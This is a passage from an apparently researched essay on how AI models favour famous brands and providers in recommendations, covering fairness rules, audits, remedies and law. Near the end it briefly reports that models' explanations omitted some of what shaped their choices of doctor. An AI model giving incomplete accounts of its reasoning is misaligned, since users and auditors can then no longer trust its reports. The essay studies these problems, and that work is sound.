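Rotating in proportion to merit gives the second plumber nearly half the work and leaves ten fewer customers in a thousand satisfied. If the second plumber satisfied only 40% of customers, that plumber would still get a third of the requests, and about 133 fewer customers in a thousand would be satisfied. To prevent such large losses, Biega and colleagues limit how much quality any list may lose. With a limit of 5%, the assistant could alternate between plumbers who satisfy 80% and 78% of customers but would never name one who satisfies 40%.

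*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) argues that uncertainty about who is better is a main cause of unfairness. If two products have 3.9 and 3.8 stars from ten reviews each, the lower-rated one could easily be better, so always putting it second is unfair. Under the paper's rule, each provider's probability of being ranked first equals its chance of being the best. If the plumbers' records cover 50 jobs each, the first plumber has about a 60% chance of being better. With 1,000 jobs each, the chance is about 86%.

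The two rules lead to different results when the plumbers' quality is certain. If they are known to satisfy exactly 80% and 78% of customers, Biega and colleagues' rule still gives the second plumber nearly half the work, while Singh and colleagues' rule gives that plumber none. Whether getting none is unfair depends on whether fairness is meant to share out work in proportion to merit or only to protect people from losing to someone who may be worse.

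Choosing by lot seems less fair when there is only one job to give. Singh and colleagues explain that a coin toss gives two equal applicants the same chance beforehand, but afterward one has the job and the other has nothing. Over many tosses, the results even out. A homeowner may rarely ask for a plumber, but the request is one of hundreds for the plumbers, so rotation can be fair to them.

Singh and colleagues tested their rule on real users at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2020. They gave 213 attendees a list of papers ranked by estimated relevance and 248 a list that also accounted for uncertainty in the estimates. The second method roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. People in both groups looked through about 11 pages of recommendations, but those with the fairer lists read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, although they bookmarked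 more. None of these differences was statistically significant. Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not seem to harm users much, but the trial was too small to rule out real harm. In simulations with film ratings, ranking quality fell by at most 2%.

Rotation also takes time in a large market. Biega and colleagues simulated rankings of Airbnb apartments in which only the top one gets attention. Without limits on quality loss, the distribution of attention in Boston became nearly fair about once every 3,944 rankings, which is the number of apartments in the data. A café in Pitenin's Bali census would similarly get its turn only after thousands of requests. The existing variation in assistants' answers is no substitute for rotation, because most of the Bali venues did not appear in any of them.

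Both rules depend on accurate estimates of merit. If fame has inflated a provider's score, sharing attention in proportion to the score preserves that advantage. Biega and colleagues suggest that equal attention may be better when people suspect the scores are biased but can't correct them.

### Reasons to prefer the famous name

Fame is often useful evidence of quality, especially when the lesser-known rival has few reviews. An established firm is also easier to check, since more sources can confirm that it exists, is still open and has the right license. This matters for language models because they sometimes invent names.

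The harm a mistake can do also matters, since a bad roofer can ruin a house. Someone who needs a roofer once in twenty years may reasonably want the safe choice, and has no obvious duty to take a risk to be fair to roofers.

These reasons are much weaker when the evidence for both options is equally good. In Chu and Hou's skincare experiment, for example, the famous brand won although the offers were otherwise equal. The provider's complaint is strongest in such cases because, if the listings are accurate, users would lose little from some variety beyond the reassurance of a familiar name.

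### Who pays for trying a newcomer?

Avoiding newcomers can also hurt both them and later customers. Suppose the known plumber satisfies 80% of customers, and a new one will satisfy either 90% or 60%, with equal probability. The new plumber's expected rate is 75%, so an assistant that does its best for each user separately will always name the known plumber, and its recommendations will never reveal whether the new one is better. Sending 20 people to the newcomer would mean one fewer satisfied customer on average. If the newcomer proved better, sending the next 1,000 customers there would satisfy about 100 more of them.

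The trial is worthwhile for the town but not for the 20 people, who asked for the best choice and didn't get it. It helps later customers only if someone records the results. Assistants usually get no data on how a job went, so unless the 20 people write reviews, they may end up worse off without helping later customers.

Singh and colleagues use a job site to show how a fairness rule shifts this harm. The site knows of one majority-group candidate worth 1 to an employer. Among, say, ten minority candidates, one is worth 1.1 and the rest are worth 0, but the site can't tell which one is better. If it always recommends the known candidate, employers lose only 0.1, so the site has little reason to learn more. Almost all the harm from its ignorance falls on the minority candidates.

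Under the fairness rule, the site has to recommend each of the ten minority candidates a tenth of the time, and the average value to employers falls to 0.11. That gives the site a strong reason to find out who the good candidate is, but employers get worse recommendations until it does. Applying the rule to only one request in ten would keep the average at about 0.91.

Biega and colleagues' method has the same problem. A newcomer starts with no missed attention to make up, but the method still needs a merit score, which is hard to estimate for someone without a record.

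### Does anyone have a right to a recommendation?

Someone who always recommends the same plumber to friends doesn't wrong the other plumbers, even if the reason is silly. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, defend a similar view of employers and lenders. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Though this may be foolish, they argue that the rejected applicants have no right to demand that an employer pursue its own interests sensibly. They make exceptions for bad reasons, such as race, and for some cases where the employer has announced other criteria. By the same reasoning, an assistant that offers helpful advice doesn't owe any plumber a mention, though it may owe something to its users.

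However, when the same system decides for a whole sector, Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in how widely a person is shut out, whether the criterion is good or bad. A sensible criterion at least offers some justification, unlike an arbitrary one. If one manager rejects an applicant for their shoelaces, the applicant loses one job, but the same rule in software that most employers use could shut them out of a career. Over a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, use HireVue to screen candidates. Competition between systems may not help if they all learn from the same data, because they can then make the same mistakes.

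Always choosing the more famous of two equally good firms is close to arbitrary in this sense. The exclusion also seems to be shared, since the models in the restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues left out many of the same venues. But a café that no assistant recommends can still get business from regulars, passersby and people who find it on a map, whereas a person whom every employer rejects has no job. Creel and Hellman's argument will apply more fully to cafés if people stop finding them in other ways. It also applies better to a self-employed accountant than to one of a large company's skincare brands, because it concerns people's opportunities.

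A friend is also easier to question, because they can say which other plumbers came to mind. Wen and colleagues argue that assistants lack "contestability", the ability of the people affected to understand and challenge a choice. They reject the objection that users can check an assistant's citations just as they check search results, because citations show only the sources that got through, not the alternatives the system filtered out. An omitted plumber is even worse off than the user, because the plumber never sees the conversation.

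Unlike a friend's change of mind, an update to a popular assistant can change the advice for a large share of its users at once. Wen and colleagues warn that small changes in how a system retrieves pages could redirect attention on this scale, even if the products haven't changed. A firm could then lose many of its referrals without anyone having judged its work.

An assistant's wide use supports a limited duty for its developer to have a good reason if the assistant keeps leaving out the same suitable providers. This doesn't mean that any plumber has a right to appear in a particular answer because the assistant is widely used.

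### When fame stands in for wealth, region or ethnicity

Favoring well-known businesses puts a group at a disadvantage if its businesses are less well known than another group's. The preference is not discrimination in itself, since a rich chef's new restaurant starts out obscure too. Suppose a city has 100 equally good restaurants, and immigrants run 50 of them. Ten of these are well known, compared with 30 of the other 50. An assistant names three restaurants per answer, with a 6% chance of naming each well-known one and a 1% chance of naming each obscure one. The average chance is then 2% for the immigrants' restaurants and 4% for the others, even if the assistant has no information about who runs them.

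A group whose members are less well known could do well when a model compares otherwise identical profiles and still rarely come up in an open-ended answer. Experiments that only change the names on those profiles would miss this. Gillani and Baig's experiment with doctors' names had the same limit, because every doctor was already in the prompt.

There is little direct evidence on this. Ma and colleagues found that few studies focus on social bias against providers. They explain that researchers rarely have data on traits such as providers' ethnicity, and that what counts as a benefit to a provider varies by field. The audits of scholar recommendations estimated ethnicity from names, but their results conflict.

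Rienecker and colleagues identified the home region of every name that appeared in at least 5% of the answers on its topic, for eight topics including laptops, hotel chains and universities. Nearly all were American, European or Asian. Four were Canadian, three were Australasian, and none came from Africa or South America. This partly reflects which regions have large international companies. The audit didn't check whether African or South American options would have suited the questions equally well, so we can't tell how much of their absence is bias.

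The language of a question can also keep local firms out of a model's recommendations. In Żatuchin's test, ChatGPT mostly left out Norwegian accounting software when someone in Oslo asked in English. A firm can therefore be well known in its own language but rarely be recommended to immigrants nearby who ask in another.

Wealthy firms can also buy prominence through advertising and public relations. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar problem in university admissions, where rich applicants may have higher test scores because they had tutors. They recommend that the admissions officer state openly what ability a given score indicates for applicants of different wealth, rather than simply subtract points. By analogy, an assistant could treat 500 press mentions as weaker evidence of quality if the firm has a large publicity budget.

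Fairness rules can themselves favor wealthy firms, depending on what they count as one provider. Biega and colleagues note that bigger organizations get more attention if a ranking adds up merit across all of a brand's products. A chain with 40 cafés would then deserve as much attention as 40 equally good independent cafés combined. Biega and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

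Even if fame carries information, using it may be unfair. Creel and Hellman point out that race or sex can sometimes help predict what an employer is looking for, but it is still wrong to reject people on that basis. Fame is different because a business can earn it. The comparison with discrimination is strongest where a group is less well known because of past exclusion. If a city's newspapers ignored immigrant cooks for decades, an assistant that relies on restaurant reviews will continue that exclusion, even if nobody intended it.

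*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that a user's economic class strongly affected which universities Mistral, Llama and Gemma models recommended most often. This may partly help poorer students, since fees matter more to them. But if a model doesn't mention famous universities to them, they may never hear about one that would have offered them a scholarship.

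## What reduces the preference, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for something less popular. Lichtenberg and colleagues tried this with films in 2024, after measuring how biased the models were to begin with. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a list of films that a person had watched, taken from a public collection of 10 million ratings, and asked for ten more. Their measure was

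bias = average log popularity of the recommended films − average log popularity of the films the person had watched

where a film's popularity is the number of ratings it has. Zero means that the recommendations are about as popular as what the person usually watches. The logarithms stop a few blockbusters with huge numbers of ratings from swamping the average. Claude 2.1 scored 0.377, so its recommendations typically had e^0.377, or about 1.5 times, as many ratings as the person's own films.

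The table converts the scores into such ratios. A hit means that the ten recommendations included a film the researchers had held back from the person's history.

| Recommender | Popularity compared with the person's own films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering, by similar films | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| Collaborative filtering, by similar users | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
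| Claude 2.1, asked to match the person's usual popularity level | 1.2 times | 4.4% |
| Claude 2.1, asked for niche films | 0.7 times | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| GPT-4, asked to match the person's usual popularity level | 1.4 times | 6.5% |
| GPT-4, asked for niche films | 0.4 times | 0.5% |

Three of the four models were less biased toward popular films than either kind of collaborative filtering, but Lichtenberg and colleagues didn't test why. Collaborative filtering learned from everyone's viewing, in which popular films dominate, while the models were given only one person's history. That may have reduced their bias, although their training text is full of popular films too.

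Their low accuracy may also have reduced the measured bias. Films picked at random from the catalogue score −4.02, so bad guesses lower a recommender's score. Replacing about one in 18 of the similar-users method's suggestions with random films would have lowered its score to Claude's.

Asking for niche films overcorrected the bias. The recommendations became less popular than what people normally watched, and GPT-4's hits fell by about 94%. That drop overstates how much worse the recommendations became, because a niche film can't count as a hit for someone who has only watched blockbusters, however much they would enjoy it. Some of the suggestions were also missing from the catalogue, which has only 10,000 films. With GPT-3.5, the number of unusable suggestions rose from 0.6 to 3.4 out of ten.

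### Did the result hold up?

A survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), still describes popularity bias as weaker in language models than in traditional recommenders, but adds that further training on recommendation data can strengthen it. In *EchoTrace* (2026), the result depended on how the language model was used. Two systems used it to write extra data for a conventional recommender, and both became more biased toward popular items on all three datasets. In a third system, the model made the recommendations itself, and bias stayed level or fell slightly. However, 4% to 13% of the items in that system's lists were invented, and invented items can make a list look more diverse.

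Two 2026 studies of brands seem to conflict. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*) asked six models, without search, to recommend products such as cordless drills and cruises. They found little relationship between how prominently the models recommended a brand and its salience, a market-research score for how readily a brand comes to mind. Monaco and colleagues put 80 Italian shoppers' questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and found that the most popular fifth of 1,176 brands came up 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

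The difference is largely in the measure of popularity. Monaco and colleagues used Google searches for the brand's name. In Malthouse and colleagues' data, Google searches were also the best predictor of a brand's place in the models' lists, with a correlation of 0.63. Both studies found that models favor brands that people often search for. Neither shows that these brands were a worse fit, since people may search more for good products.

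### Describing the need

Models tend to answer generic questions with the best-known names, so adding details might help. Monaco and colleagues put three sentences about an imaginary buyer before each question, covering the buyer's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price. Without these sentences, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.98 more answers out of 100. With a thrifty buyer, the gap fell to 0.80. It was 0.85 when the researchers changed the attitude to price and 0.89 when they changed the buyer's profile, although 0.89 was not clearly different from 0.98.

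Describing the buyer reduces the preference by less than a fifth, but the user only has to add a few sentences. The description may work partly by changing what the model searches for. In three of the four sectors, 86% to 96% of the answers for thrifty buyers involved a search that included a word about price, compared with 25% to 46% when the question had no buyer description. The study didn't check whether the new recommendations suited the buyers better.

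Malthouse and colleagues found larger changes for two brands. The tool brand Craftsman and the clothing brand L.L.Bean never appeared when the request named only a product category. When the request described a realistic buyer, such as a weekend builder who learns from YouTube, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. With wording from the brands' own marketing, the shares rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean.

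The models evidently had information about both brands but rarely used it without the right cue. However, few shoppers would describe a jacket in L.L.Bean's marketing language unless they already had the brand in mind. The researchers also picked these brands because they had scored zero, so their shares could only rise. Both are large, established companies, and a model may not name a small firm that barely appeared in its training data, whatever the wording.

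Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked models for lists of 100 physicists under various conditions, such as gender balance or fewer than 1,000 citations each. These conditions made the lists more diverse overall but less accurate. The survey suggests raising the temperature to get less popular items, but in Espín-Noboa and Méndez's audit this made answers less reliable without making them much more diverse.

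Adding details to a prompt can even make a list more uniform. In the audit of 43 models by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues, prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate lists, but the scholars on them were similar to one another and skewed toward the highly productive. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists.

### Supplying the candidates and hiding their names

If a model is given a complete list of candidates, it doesn't have to recall any from memory. Chen and colleagues found in their restaurant audit that such lists also nearly eliminate invented names, with both 2025 and 2026 models. But the models still never chose about two-fifths of the venues on the lists, which gave only names and addresses. A useful list would also need prices, ratings and opening hours, and someone would have to keep it up to date, which is feasible for a shop's own catalogue but hard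 for a list of every plumber in a city.

Giving the model a list of candidates does not remove its preference for a familiar name among equal offers. Chu and Hou found that preference even when the prompt included every candidate. The obvious remedy is to hide the names while the model compares the offers and restore them afterward, as journals do in anonymous review. No one seems to have tested this on product recommendations, but existing experiments suggest what would happen.

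If the names were hidden, nothing would distinguish Chu and Hou's ten identical creams. The model would then probably choose by list order, which strongly affects models' choices in other shopping tests. Hiding names therefore needs to be combined with shuffling the list, or the advantage passes from the famous brand to whichever brand is listed first.

The text can also reveal a hidden name. When Monaco and colleagues asked models to guess the brand, the models got it right 38% of the time. This probably overstates the problem, because a model does not have to guess the brand to compare products.

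Hiding names sometimes removes useful information. For example, a brand's record of honoring its warranties may not appear on the product page. An assistant could replace the name with the relevant facts, such as the length of the warranty and the number of complaints, if it can find them.

Telling a model to ignore fame is easier than removing signs of it from the prompt, but less reliable. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore the credentials on academic papers, a strong instruction only partly worked, and a mild one slightly increased the credentials' influence on the most advanced models. Leaving the credentials out of the prompt would have prevented any direct effect.

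### Searching in better places

Web search had conflicting effects in the audits of doctors and restaurants. Monaco and colleagues found that it had no effect on popularity bias. A tenfold difference in Google searches was associated with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 more with it. When web search was available, Gemini used it for only 44% of the questions, but GPT-5.5 and Perplexity used it for nearly all of them, so unused search tools don't explain the result.

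Models may favor prominent brands partly because they include those brands' names in their first search. Of the brands GPT-5.5 went on to mention for travel questions, its first search named 45% of those in the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those in the least popular fifth. For insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. A search for "Booking.com cancellation policy" is unlikely to turn up a small travel agency. Assistants could start with a search that names no brands, though no one seems to have tested whether this reduces the preference.

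Official registries are a better place to look, because they list every licensed provider, whether or not anyone has written about it. In the audit by Ibrahim and Zaki, search improved quality most clearly for nursing homes, where the answers relied heavily on Medicare's records. But the assistant chose its own sources, so the audit doesn't test what happens when a developer directs it to a registry. Most countries lack registries like the American ones. Some of the nursing home citations also led to commercial sites that repackage Medicare's data and could use it to promote particular homes.

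Search also made Ibrahim and Zaki's prompts cost about eight times as much, because the assistant ran five to seven searches per answer and the developer charged for each one.

Using several search engines together finds more than using one. Jack and colleagues found that many specialist brands surfaced only through outside search tools. A user can get some of the same benefit by asking two assistants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini, given the same shopping question, shared on average only 5.4% of their cited websites, and shared none in 76.7% of comparisons. Repeating a question also helps a little, since three ChatGPT answers together cited an average of 5.6 different websites, compared with 2.7 for one answer. But citing more websites doesn't guarantee that lesser-known firms will appear, because ten review sites can all recommend a well-known brand such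 as Sony.

### Re-ranking and rotation

Developers of ordinary recommender systems can correct the bias in training or after the system has produced its list. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes several methods for systems built on language models. One, GPTRec, rewards a model during training for accuracy and subtracts a penalty for popularity:

reward = accuracy − λ × average popularity of the recommended items

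Raising λ makes the system recommend more obscure items but reduces its accuracy. Another method, IFairLRS, gives some training examples more weight and then reorders the results so that each group of items makes up about the same share of recommendations as of users' past choices. If a fifth of what people watched was documentaries, about a fifth of the recommendations should be too. The survey describes a third method, D2LR, which gives rare tokens more weight in training. This may also give more weight to mistakes in the data about rare items.

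A penalty on popularity lowers the rank of well-known options whether or not they deserve their fame. In a town where most of the good clinics are well known, it would send patients to worse ones. IFairLRS partly avoids this by basing its target on users' past choices, but an assistant answering a stranger has no such history, and past choices may reflect earlier popularity bias.

Rotating among near-equal options fits the problem better, because it changes only the choices that would otherwise depend on fame. It lowers the average rating of the recommended options, but by a predictable amount. If an assistant rotates evenly among three accountants with estimated ratings of 4.70, 4.65 and 4.60, its users lose 0.05 stars on average compared with always getting the first. Capping the rating gap between the options limits this loss, as in the work on fairness of exposure.

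Rotation requires the assistant to have good estimates for every candidate, including those it would not have thought of, so it has to come after a complete list or a broad search. No one seems to have tested deliberate rotation in a 2025 or 2026 assistant.

### Showing where a name came from

None of these remedies helps a user tell a checked recommendation from a guess. Ibrahim and Zaki propose that assistants state the kind of source behind each name. For example, an assistant might say that it confirmed one nursing home in Medicare's register and that another comes only from its training. They prefer this to a confidence score because models often express confidence in wrong answers. An assistant that has searched could label each name using the citations it already has.

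They argue that, when answering without search, models should honestly disclose their limits by refusing to recommend anyone in fields where they invent most of the names. That is reasonable for doctors, since few of the doctors GPT-5.6 Terra named from memory matched a real one in the right city. It is harder to defend for nursing homes, because a third of the recommended homes were real, and those were on average better than the local market. For nursing homes, a warning to check the name might serve users better than a refusal.

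A source label could also omit pages that influenced the recommendation. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface, a search returned 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three, but the uncited pages may have affected the choice too. A label also doesn't reduce prominence bias by itself, because a famous clinic can be in the register as well. It mainly helps users discount recommendations based on marketing pages.

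To address omissions more directly, Wen and colleagues suggest putting an "Alternative evidence" button beside each answer. It would show the results of a separate search for the same question, so users could see options the first search missed. This might work well, because small changes to a search can bring up quite different sources. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of websites every time. But both searches could miss the same small firm, and no one has tested the button on users.

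Wen and colleagues also want assistants to label answers that rely on sources with commercial ties. To avoid false alarms, the label would appear only when there are clear signals, such as affiliate links or a page's own sponsorship tag. It would therefore miss a firm that pays someone to praise it on a forum without disclosing the payment. Labels may also make people distrust accurate information, so the researchers recommend testing the wording in experiments first.

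### Advertising and the law

Developers' commercial interests are a separate concern from prominence. In August 2026, OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the ads are most likely to appear with requests for product recommendations. OpenAI and Google also have agreements for live access to Reddit's data, and OpenAI has one with the publisher Axel Springer. Wen and colleagues call on developers to separate paid influence from other evidence and to demote sources that hide it. Banning paid influence would not remove prominence bias, because the real brands in Chu and Hou's experiment won every choice between identical offers without paying anyone.

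Much of the law has the same gap. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission Act and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive both cover deceptive or misleading advertising, but an unpaid preference for a famous brand isn't advertising. A claim that a product is the best might be easier to challenge, though it's an open question whether a regulator could treat it as misleading. ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of the answers that recommended one. When asked the same question repeatedly, assistants called something the best in some answers but not in others for 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant.

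Competition rules mostly concern whether a company favors products it owns. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeeper" platforms to rank their own products above similar ones from rivals, and the UK's competition authority can impose comparable rules on firms it designates. These rules could apply to an assistant that favors its developer's products, but they don't stop it from favoring Sony over a small headphone maker.

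*Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) examines how website owners could instead use copyright and unfair competition law. Those claims mostly depend on an AI search engine having used the owner's content and kept the visitors, so they would probably not help a café that lost customers because the search engine never found it or used its content.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering the problem. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act at the end of August 2026. OpenAI therefore has to undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and address systemic risks from the service, including risks to people who buy online. The act has no rule for how an assistant should choose between a famous firm and an obscure one. A regulator would have to show that the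 preference harms consumers on a large scale, which would require evidence of the answers they actually receive.

### Auditing what people actually see

Most researchers collect that evidence through developer interfaces (APIs), which programmers use to build a model into their own software. APIs let researchers choose the exact model, and they are cheap. Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through them costs roughly $50 to $300. But ordinary people use the website or app, where the developer may run a different model with different search settings.

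Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared consumer websites with APIs by sending each shopping question to the website and then, usually within a fifth of a second of getting the answer, to the API. They chose the API models that seemed closest to those on the websites.

| Overlap in cited websites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website and API, same question | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Website, same question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
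| API, same question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

Some of the mismatch is ordinary variation, since neither version cites the same sources every time. But a website answer and an API answer overlap about half as much as two website answers do. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers more often and technology magazines less often than its website did. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube. An auditor who used only ChatGPT's API could therefore overestimate how much a firm gains from its own site. The study didn't compare the products that the two versions recommended, so it didn't measure the effect on prominence bias.

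Regulators need the API as well, because it can show at which stage a firm was left out. OpenAI's API lists both the pages a search returned and those the answer cited, so an auditor can see whether the search missed a small firm's website or found it but the answer didn't cite it. Google's API doesn't separate the two. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers could give auditors controlled access and summary reports on which sources a search can return, perhaps through the supervised test programs that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

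One audit won't be enough, since each new model can behave differently. Gillani and Baig recommend repeating the same randomized test on every release, which they say takes a day. They consider this more useful than requiring assistants to explain themselves, and their results support that view, because the models' explanations left out some of what had influenced their choices of doctor. Monaco and colleagues suggest that before releasing a model, developers swap the names on otherwise identical pages and check whether the ranking changes. Such tests cover only the choice among supplied candidates, so an assistant could pass them and still never find most small firms.
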